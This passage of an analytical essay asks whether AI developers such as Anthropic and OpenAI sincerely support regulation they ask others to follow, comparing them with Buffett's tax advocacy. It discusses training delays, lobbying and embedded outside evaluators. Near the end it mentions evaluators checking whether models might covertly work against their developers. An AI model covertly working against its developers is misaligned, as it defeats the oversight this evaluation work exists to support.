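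Amodei answers that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, because the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* cites his estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. If he is right, Anthropic has treated some of its lead as Cohen's excuse requires, holding it for the cause and giving it up when necessary. That is to the company's credit, but it doesn't show whether the lead it kept did more good than harm.

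The excuse also depends on what a company uses its influence for. According to an October Politico report relayed by Tech Trenches, Anthropic had been pitching a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. An Anthropic policy lead soon promised to revise the wording about the states, and Amodei's November proposal was much stricter. If Anthropic had stopped at the October draft, it would have been using whatever access to Congress its lead in AI gave it to seek fairly weak limits.

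The defence "I do more good by keeping my position" is therefore a reasonable argument for Anthropic to stay close to the frontier, but a poor argument for it to be ahead of everyone else.

### What restraint costs a company with investors

Buffett couldn't plausibly claim that he couldn't afford $5 million. A chief executive who says that slowing down would cost too much seems to have a better excuse, because investors, employees and customers would lose by it too. He has also promised to look after the company's interests, whereas Buffett had no such duty to protect his own wealth.

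Anthropic's legal structure takes away much of this advantage. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose most of the board. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concluded that public shareholders would have no say in how the company is run. They can't order Amodei to speed up, though they can sell their shares.

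Investors also can't claim that nobody told them. Tech Trenches found that the filing had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining a new model and warned that safety measures might cost revenue. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) noted that Amodei published his essay less than two weeks after the shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news. Index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but there is little sign that it cost them much.

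Anthropic could less easily afford to stop for years. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported that it had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. He also quoted a Wall Street Journal estimate that it owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so its savings would cover two to three years of payments if it earned nothing. It would still earn a great deal from existing models at first, but less as competitors released better ones. A permanent stop might well ruin the company, but six weeks didn't, and a longer wait between models probably wouldn't.

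Developers have a stronger defence than Buffett in one respect. He would have paid about $5 million whether or not other millionaires paid too, but a developer loses much more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rivals. Amodei argued in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Mowshowitz interpreted the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do more and more of the work of improving AI. If that's true, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement that applied only to Anthropic would threaten its whole business, while the same limit on everyone would leave its rank roughly unchanged. The potential loss is therefore a fair reason for a developer to want a rule before it stops, but a bad reason for refusing to give up a few weeks of its lead.

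### A fair share of restraint

The most serious difference between the two cases counts against the developers. When Buffett keeps his $5 million, he leaves a need unmet, but he doesn't create the deficit. When a frontier developer trains a more capable model, it adds to the danger it warns of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Buffett only has to explain why he isn't helping more, while Anthropic has to justify exposing other people to a risk. It may not be enough that somebody else would build the model anyway. In the 2025 forum argument, one participant said that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to work. Another replied that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a dying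 patient. The surgeon is a better comparison if Anthropic really does lower the total risk, although surgeons usually get the patient's consent.

This affects all three answers to the question of what a supporter owes before a rule exists. The least demanding answer was that supporting the rule is enough. That position is reasonable for tax but much harder to defend when the conduct is dangerous, as the comparison with drink-driving showed.

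The middle answer was that the tax advocate owes her fair share, which for Anthropic would be the wait it wants the law to impose. Its trial wait is much shorter, at 14 days. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the 14 days apply only to models that exceed the highest capability yet reached, and Anthropic will keep using them for safety and security research if it has confirmed they are safe for internal use. Can it defend waiting 14 days instead of, say, 75?

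An AI developer can say that it would fall behind its rivals if it alone waited before letting its researchers use each new model, but not if they all waited. The size of the setback depends on how useful the newest model is to those researchers. If they work a third more slowly without it, and the company finishes a new model every 120 days, a 75-day wait would lose the company 25 days of progress per model, or about 75 days a year. Starting with a 90-day lead, it could wait the full 75 days each time, which is its fair share, for more than a year before anyone caught up. With a 14-day wait, it would lose only about 14 days a year, and its lead would last more than six years.

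These figures are invented, and Anthropic may not have a 90-day lead. But if it has anything like one, fear of being overtaken doesn't explain why it chose to wait only 14 days. A conditional supporter in its position could wait the full 75 days for the next two or three models, see whether others did the same, and shorten the wait if they didn't. A better defence is that the 14-day wait is an experiment, because a company may reasonably try a new procedure on a small scale before relying on it. That defence will become less convincing if the wait is still 14 days a year from now.

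The most demanding answer was that willing people must make up for what others fail to do. This makes sense for money, since the Treasury can spend Buffett's dollars in place of another millionaire's. But if five developers ought to wait 75 days each and four refuse, Anthropic can't make up for them by waiting 375 days, because that wouldn't slow the other four. It could do more in other ways, such as by giving competitors its safety methods or paying for research that anyone can use. Horton thought that we must make up for other people's failures when much is at stake and the extra burden is small. His argument applies well to publishing a safety method, which may be a small burden for a company and may protect people from its competitors' models as well as its own.

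All of this measures Anthropic against its own proposal, and a milder proposal requires less of the company that makes it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. If theirs is the right rule, a developer's fair share is to stop trying to build it. And if training the next model would be reckless whatever anyone else did, a fair share is the wrong measure, because the duty to avoid recklessness isn't divided among developers, just as each driver has to stay sober whatever other drivers do.

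The table treats a unilateral stop and a larger unilateral step separately, because several of the defences work for one and not the other.

| Defence | Rich tax campaigner who won't pay extra | Developer that won't stop | Developer that won't take a larger step |
|---|---|---|---|
| I asked for a rule, not a sacrifice | Good | Good if it wants everyone to stop, otherwise beside the point | Good, except where its own standard is unconditional |
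| My share is too small to matter | Good for a payment to the Treasury | Poor | Poor |
| Others would gain from my restraint | Hardly applies | Strong if its rivals are less careful and unlikely to follow | Weak while the step costs less than its lead |
| I do more good by keeping my position | Covers only wealth that buys useful influence | Fair for staying near the frontier, poor for leading | Weak |
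| It would cost me too much | Poor for Buffett | Plausible for a long stop | Poor for Anthropic |

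## How to tell a conditional supporter from someone who will never pay

Anthropic wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, waits 14 days itself, and calls that an experiment. A conditional supporter might do this, and so might a free rider who wanted to look like one. Refusing to go further alone fits both, but they differ in other ways that people can look for before any rule exists. Five questions help:

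1. Has the supporter said publicly what others would have to do before she joined them?
2. Is her condition specific, and could others ever meet it?
3. Does she work for the rule, including versions that would bind her?
4. Has she taken any steps that don't depend on what others do?
5. Can outsiders check whether she keeps her word?

Some answers are stronger evidence than others. Suppose that 90% of conditional supporters would state their condition if asked, and that 60% of free riders would too, since saying so commits them to nothing. Stating a condition then multiplies the odds that the speaker is a conditional supporter by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, while not stating one multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or a quarter. Suppose also that half of conditional supporters would make a sacrifice alone, but only a tenth of free riders would. Making the sacrifice multiplies the odds by 5, and not making it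 multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or a little over a half.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Failing to state conditions lowers the odds that someone is a conditional supporter more than stating them raises those odds, while taking a costly step raises the odds more than not taking one lowers them. A stated condition and a costly step would together raise even odds to 7.5 to 1 if the two pieces of evidence were independent. They often aren't, since a good publicity department can arrange both.

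### Why the tests work and how to cheat on them

A conditional supporter has a reason to state her condition, because other people like her may be waiting to hear it. A free rider who states one risks having others meet it and expect her to pay. She can reduce that risk by keeping the condition vague or by finding fault with whatever others do.

She can also set a condition that is unlikely to be met. Suppose ten other people matter and each has a 90% chance of joining, independently of the rest. If she insists on all ten, she has a 35% chance of having to pay, compared with 93% if she requires at least eight. Insisting on everybody lets a single refusal release her from paying, even though the condition sounds fair.

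Campaigning for a rule is harder to interpret. In the public goods game, a selfish player would vote for a rule that bound everyone and would do even better under one that exempted her, so a rule's exemptions and thresholds are worth checking. Campaigning is strong evidence of sincere support only when the rule would leave the campaigner worse off. A campaigner can also fake support by backing the rule in public while lobbying against each bill, or by opposing every local rule in favour of a national one that nobody expects to pass.

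A step taken alone tells us something only if it costs enough. Let *R* be what a good reputation is worth to either type, and let *V* be the extra value that a conditional supporter puts on bringing the rule closer. If a step costs *c*, a free rider takes it when *c* is less than *R*, and a conditional supporter takes it when *c* is less than *R* + *V*. The step therefore separates them only when

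*R* < *c* < *R* + *V*.

Below that range, both the conditional supporter and the free rider take the step, and above it neither does. A free rider can also claim that something she needed to do anyway was a sacrifice.

A conditional supporter should welcome inspection, because she holds back out of doubt that others will do their part, and she can hardly ask to inspect them while refusing inspection herself. A free rider who must submit to inspection will try to choose the inspector, limit what the inspector sees, or edit the inspector's report.

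### Buffett's match and Engelhorn's gift

In a January 2012 interview with Time magazine, Buffett responded to the Republicans who had been telling him to write a cheque. He promised to match, dollar for dollar, whatever Republican members of Congress voluntarily paid towards the national debt, and to pay three dollars for every one from the Republican leader in the Senate, Mitch McConnell. Scott Rigell, a congressman from Virginia who was already giving back 15% of his salary, accepted. Buffett agreed to pay $49,000 to match two years of Rigell's gifts.

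Buffett's condition was specific, and one person could meet it without waiting for the rest. It could also have cost him real money. Congress had 289 Republicans, and if each had given 15% of the standard $174,000 salary, he would have owed about $7.5 million, more than the $5 million that was roughly his fair share for a year. He ended up paying about 1% of that share.

Buffett had good reason to expect to pay little, though, because the people he challenged opposed the tax and mostly thought that the government already spent too much. An offer to match other millionaires who wanted to pay more would have been riskier, because some of them might have accepted. The match is decent evidence that Buffett would pay if others did, but it also let him make fun of his critics for only $49,000.

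Buffett's campaigning is better evidence, since a selfish Buffett would have opposed the tax. But in his article he asked only for higher rates on income, which he would barely notice. A 2% annual tax on his Berkshire shares would have taken about $760 million a year, about 150 times as much as the Buffett rule.

Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress descended from the founder of the chemical company BASF, went much further. She had campaigned for Austria to tax inheritances like hers, which it stopped doing in 2008. After her grandmother died, she gave away €25 million, about 90% of her inheritance, and let a council of 50 randomly chosen Austrian residents decide where it went. In June 2024 the council announced that it had divided the money among 77 organisations.

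Someone who cared only about money would not give up nine-tenths of a fortune for a reputation, so it would be very odd if Engelhorn were faking her support for higher taxes. She also gave up control of the money, as a taxpayer does, by letting a council choose the recipients, and the list of recipients is public. Buffett picks his own charities and thinks they will use his money better than the government would, so critics can say that he wants control.

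Engelhorn isn't a conditional supporter, because she paid without waiting for anyone else. Her gift removes the doubt about her sincerity, but it leaves every other Austrian heir untaxed, so she still needs the law she campaigned for. Thöni and Volk found that people who give regardless of what others do are very rare in experiments, so it would be a mistake to treat everyone less generous than her as a fraud.

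### What would be enough?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key companies. Soon afterwards a post on an internet forum asked the labs to decide on their positions and publish them. It suggested wording, such as that a lab would support a pause on certain terms, or that it would pause if a particular rival agreed to certain conditions.

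By then seven DeepMind researchers had signed the letter, but none from Anthropic and probably none from OpenAI's research staff. The post accepted that silence can sometimes help a negotiation, and asked any lab with that reason to say so. One reader thought competition law might explain the silence, because regulators had raided the offices of clothing companies that discussed slowing their fashion cycles to reduce waste. That is a fair worry about promises between rivals, but a weaker excuse for not telling a legislature what law a lab would accept.

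Another reader wanted the labs to do something harder and say when their work would become too dangerous to continue even if everyone else kept racing. Anthropic gave an answer of that kind six months later in its first scaling policy, and withdrew it in February 2026.

Mowshowitz reports that the writer Scott Alexander has since made the same request, asking Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. In March, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Alexander had described a protest that asked companies for a similar commitment, to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop. He called the request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed. He wrote that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like it, so the protesters left that company alone, and that Anthropic had expressed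 interest without making an explicit commitment.

Hassabis therefore does only slightly better than Amodei on the first test, because the protesters' condition does badly on the second. A developer risks almost nothing by promising to stop once every AI company in the world stops. Tech Trenches made this complaint about Anthropic's June proposal for a joint slowdown, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". A more useful promise would name the three or four companies that have to join and the evidence that would show they had.

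Anthropic is much clearer about slowing AI development than about stopping it. Amodei has said how many days the waiting period should last and what sort of agency would enforce it. He has listed his objections to a stop that included everyone, but hasn't said whether they would be enough to reject it without the one about authoritarian states. If he thinks they would be, saying so would lose him some support among people who fear AI, but it would also end the suspicion that he is using China as an excuse.

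OpenAI hasn't said where its first common limit should fall, so nobody could tell whether other companies had done enough to oblige OpenAI to act. Elon Musk of xAI has been even less specific. According to Alberto, Musk expressed support for Amodei's plan in September, but he hasn't said what xAI would do under it.

Scott Alexander doesn't run an AI company, but he too wants everyone to stop together without demanding that anyone stop alone. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* summarises his argument against SURA, Alexander's name for the view that companies, employees and countries must "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. If it doesn't, the world will depend on careful people inside the leading companies, who would leave if they took the advice to stop. Mowshowitz disagrees, and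 thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Neither of them has a share price to protect, and they still disagree, so a developer's conditional position isn't by itself evidence of bad faith.

### The bills they backed and the bills they fought

The clearest early difference between the two leading companies was over SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked the governor to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed a European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The proposal was a defensible way to avoid duplicate paperwork, but it would also have let OpenAI comply with California's rules without accepting any new duty.

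Political spending followed a similar pattern. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, with more than $100 million in commitments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among its main backers. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's safety bill for frontier developers. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

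Brockman gave to the fund as a private citizen, and the fund says it wants a single national law instead of many state laws. A conditional supporter could want that too, because a state law reaches only some of the world's companies. But she would put at least as much effort into getting the national law as into stopping the state ones. In November Brockman signed OpenAI's call for limits on how capable AI may become. Until he or the company spends a comparable amount supporting an actual bill, his spending is better evidence of what he wants than his essay.

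Anthropic's record is better but imperfect. The draft bill it showed congressional staff in October would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Tech Trenches, critics said this would cancel parts of SB 53, the law Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz judged the draft not clearly better than no bill, because it would have replaced so much state law.

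The leak led to an unusually direct argument about which kind of company Anthropic is. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the draft, listed conduct he thought was at odds with its reputation, including the bill, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, its dropped promise to pause, and a separate, weaker set of safety commitments written to comply with the law. Amodei replied with his own list, which included the endorsement of SB 53, the delay of Mythos, a clash with the Department of War, support for export controls that OpenAI no longer backed, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

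Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had given up a good deal by making these choices, but thought that in several cases it had had little choice. Only some of them help show whether Anthropic is a conditional supporter. Export controls hold back Chinese competitors, so a selfish American company would also favour them. Endorsing SB 53 is better evidence, because the law binds Anthropic. The weaker commitments are evidence against conditional support, since a company that wants rules to work has no obvious reason to give the regulator a softer document than the one it follows itself.

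Amodei's November proposal repaired much of the damage. He now wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have followed the law. He also fought a 2025 attempt to block state regulation without replacing it with any federal law. But as Tech Trenches pointed out, the speed limit still has no bill, sponsor or committee behind it.

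Amodei's lobbying is also weaker evidence of his motives than Buffett's was. Buffett stood to lose money if his lobbying succeeded. Anthropic might gain, because a speed limit on everyone would let it keep most of its lead, and an established company can handle audits and waiting periods more easily than a small one trying to catch up. Amodei answers that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That would spare most small companies, but not one about to reach the frontier. Anthropic could therefore support his bill out of either self-interest or public spirit.

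### Was the six-week delay a sacrifice?

Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining is its most expensive recent step, but there are reasons to doubt it besides its short length. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date in November, or will see the new one in January. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to begin. It kept releasing products in the meantime, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI.

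The first reply is that on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that Anthropic's stated reason was to protect the model's weights from theft. Tech Trenches regards this and the November announcement as the same delay, but it concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk and therefore believes that a delay did occur.

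The filing date also favors Anthropic. If the original start was in November, the company disclosed the delay before missing that date. A firm that had simply fallen behind schedule would more likely have waited until it was late and then called the delay a safety measure. Anthropic might still have been behind schedule, but that explanation now requires assuming it saw the delay coming.

The prospectus also weakens the argument from the share price. Investors had known about a delay for five weeks, so the rise on 30 November, when index funds had to buy the stock anyway, can't have been their first reaction to it. Tech Trenches argues both that the delay was already known and that the market's reaction shows it cost nothing, but the first claim weakens the second.

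Revenue from new models is a better guide to the cost. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. Mowshowitz puts the quarter's total at $16.8 billion, so those models brought in more than $13 billion. When a model is late, the company has to sell older ones for longer while competitors release theirs. This won't affect Anthropic until some time after January, and its smaller research projects will make up for part of it, but it would be surprising if the delay cost nothing.

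The delay probably did hurt Anthropic, but it is much less certain that the harm outweighed the gain in reputation, *R*. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after selling $81 billion of shares, when Congress, customers and possible recruits were all watching, so *R* was unusually large. This makes the October disclosure better evidence than the November essay. In a prospectus Anthropic had every incentive to sound like a normal company, and Mowshowitz thought it was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. He also took the document to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would adopt the other pacing measures only if the whole industry did. A month later it had added the 14-day wait on its own, which went further than it had told investors to expect.

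The critics mostly missed a different weakness of the delay, which is that its length depends on Anthropic's own safety work and not on what OpenAI or Google does. Buffett, by contrast, told the Republicans exactly how to make him pay more. Amodei could have said that Anthropic would wait another six weeks if OpenAI also waited six weeks, which would have given his rivals an offer to accept or refuse. A delay without such an offer may be prudent, but it is a poor way to find out whether there are other conditional supporters.

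In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project proposed that the United States, rather than a single company, make the first move by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China". It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. A conditional supporter can risk such a move because it can be reversed, and the other side knows in advance what its refusal would lead to.

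### Who gets to look inside

These doubts about dates would shrink if someone independent could see the calendar. Embedded evaluators are the obvious candidates, and in September both Anthropic and OpenAI promised them access like an employee's. Anthropic had already let in researchers from METR, who were there from 12 August to 29 October. They found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and it speaks well for the arrangement that this was awkward for a company asking everyone to slow down. But Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take more on METR's word than they would like.

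AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September from more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations, sets out what embedding evaluators in AI companies requires. The letter says that no AI company should own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on what it finds. Companies should admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should control what they write, and disclose their methods, their findings and how much access they had. Apollo Research, which does this work, added in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

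OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought that OpenAI had picked good assessors and deserved credit for doing so voluntarily, but that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

The terms for Apollo Research show how much the details matter. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is a good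 term because it lets Apollo reveal obstruction even when the information itself stays unpublished.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has a more doubtful role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the arrangement looked a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. The work will probably make the models safer, but it will do less to reassure a rival, who needs an assessor with no reason to keep OpenAI happy.

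A conditional supporter deciding whether to slow down would also need to know whether its rival OpenAI has done so, and these evaluators aren't checking that. Apollo is checking whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers, and METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Those are important questions, but a company could pass every test of its models' behaviour while training them as fast as it liked.

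Anthropic has the same gap. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which research falls under the 14-day wait, since the line between making a model safer and making it more capable is often unclear. He doesn't say that anyone is doing so now, or that Anthropic will publish a record of how it uses each new model during the wait. He also wrote in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Tech Trenches soon applied that to the 14-day wait.

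This is the test the developers could most easily do better on, because passing it need not slow them down. Anthropic could let an evaluator see the original schedule for its next model, confirm the day in January or later when pretraining begins, and read the logs for the first 14 days after each new model. The evaluator could then publish a few dates and a yes or no without revealing any trade secrets. OpenAI could do the same for its pauses. A company that is really waiting for its rivals would want them to have those dates, so if nobody outside has seen them by the end of spring, critics will have a better argument than the one based on the share price.
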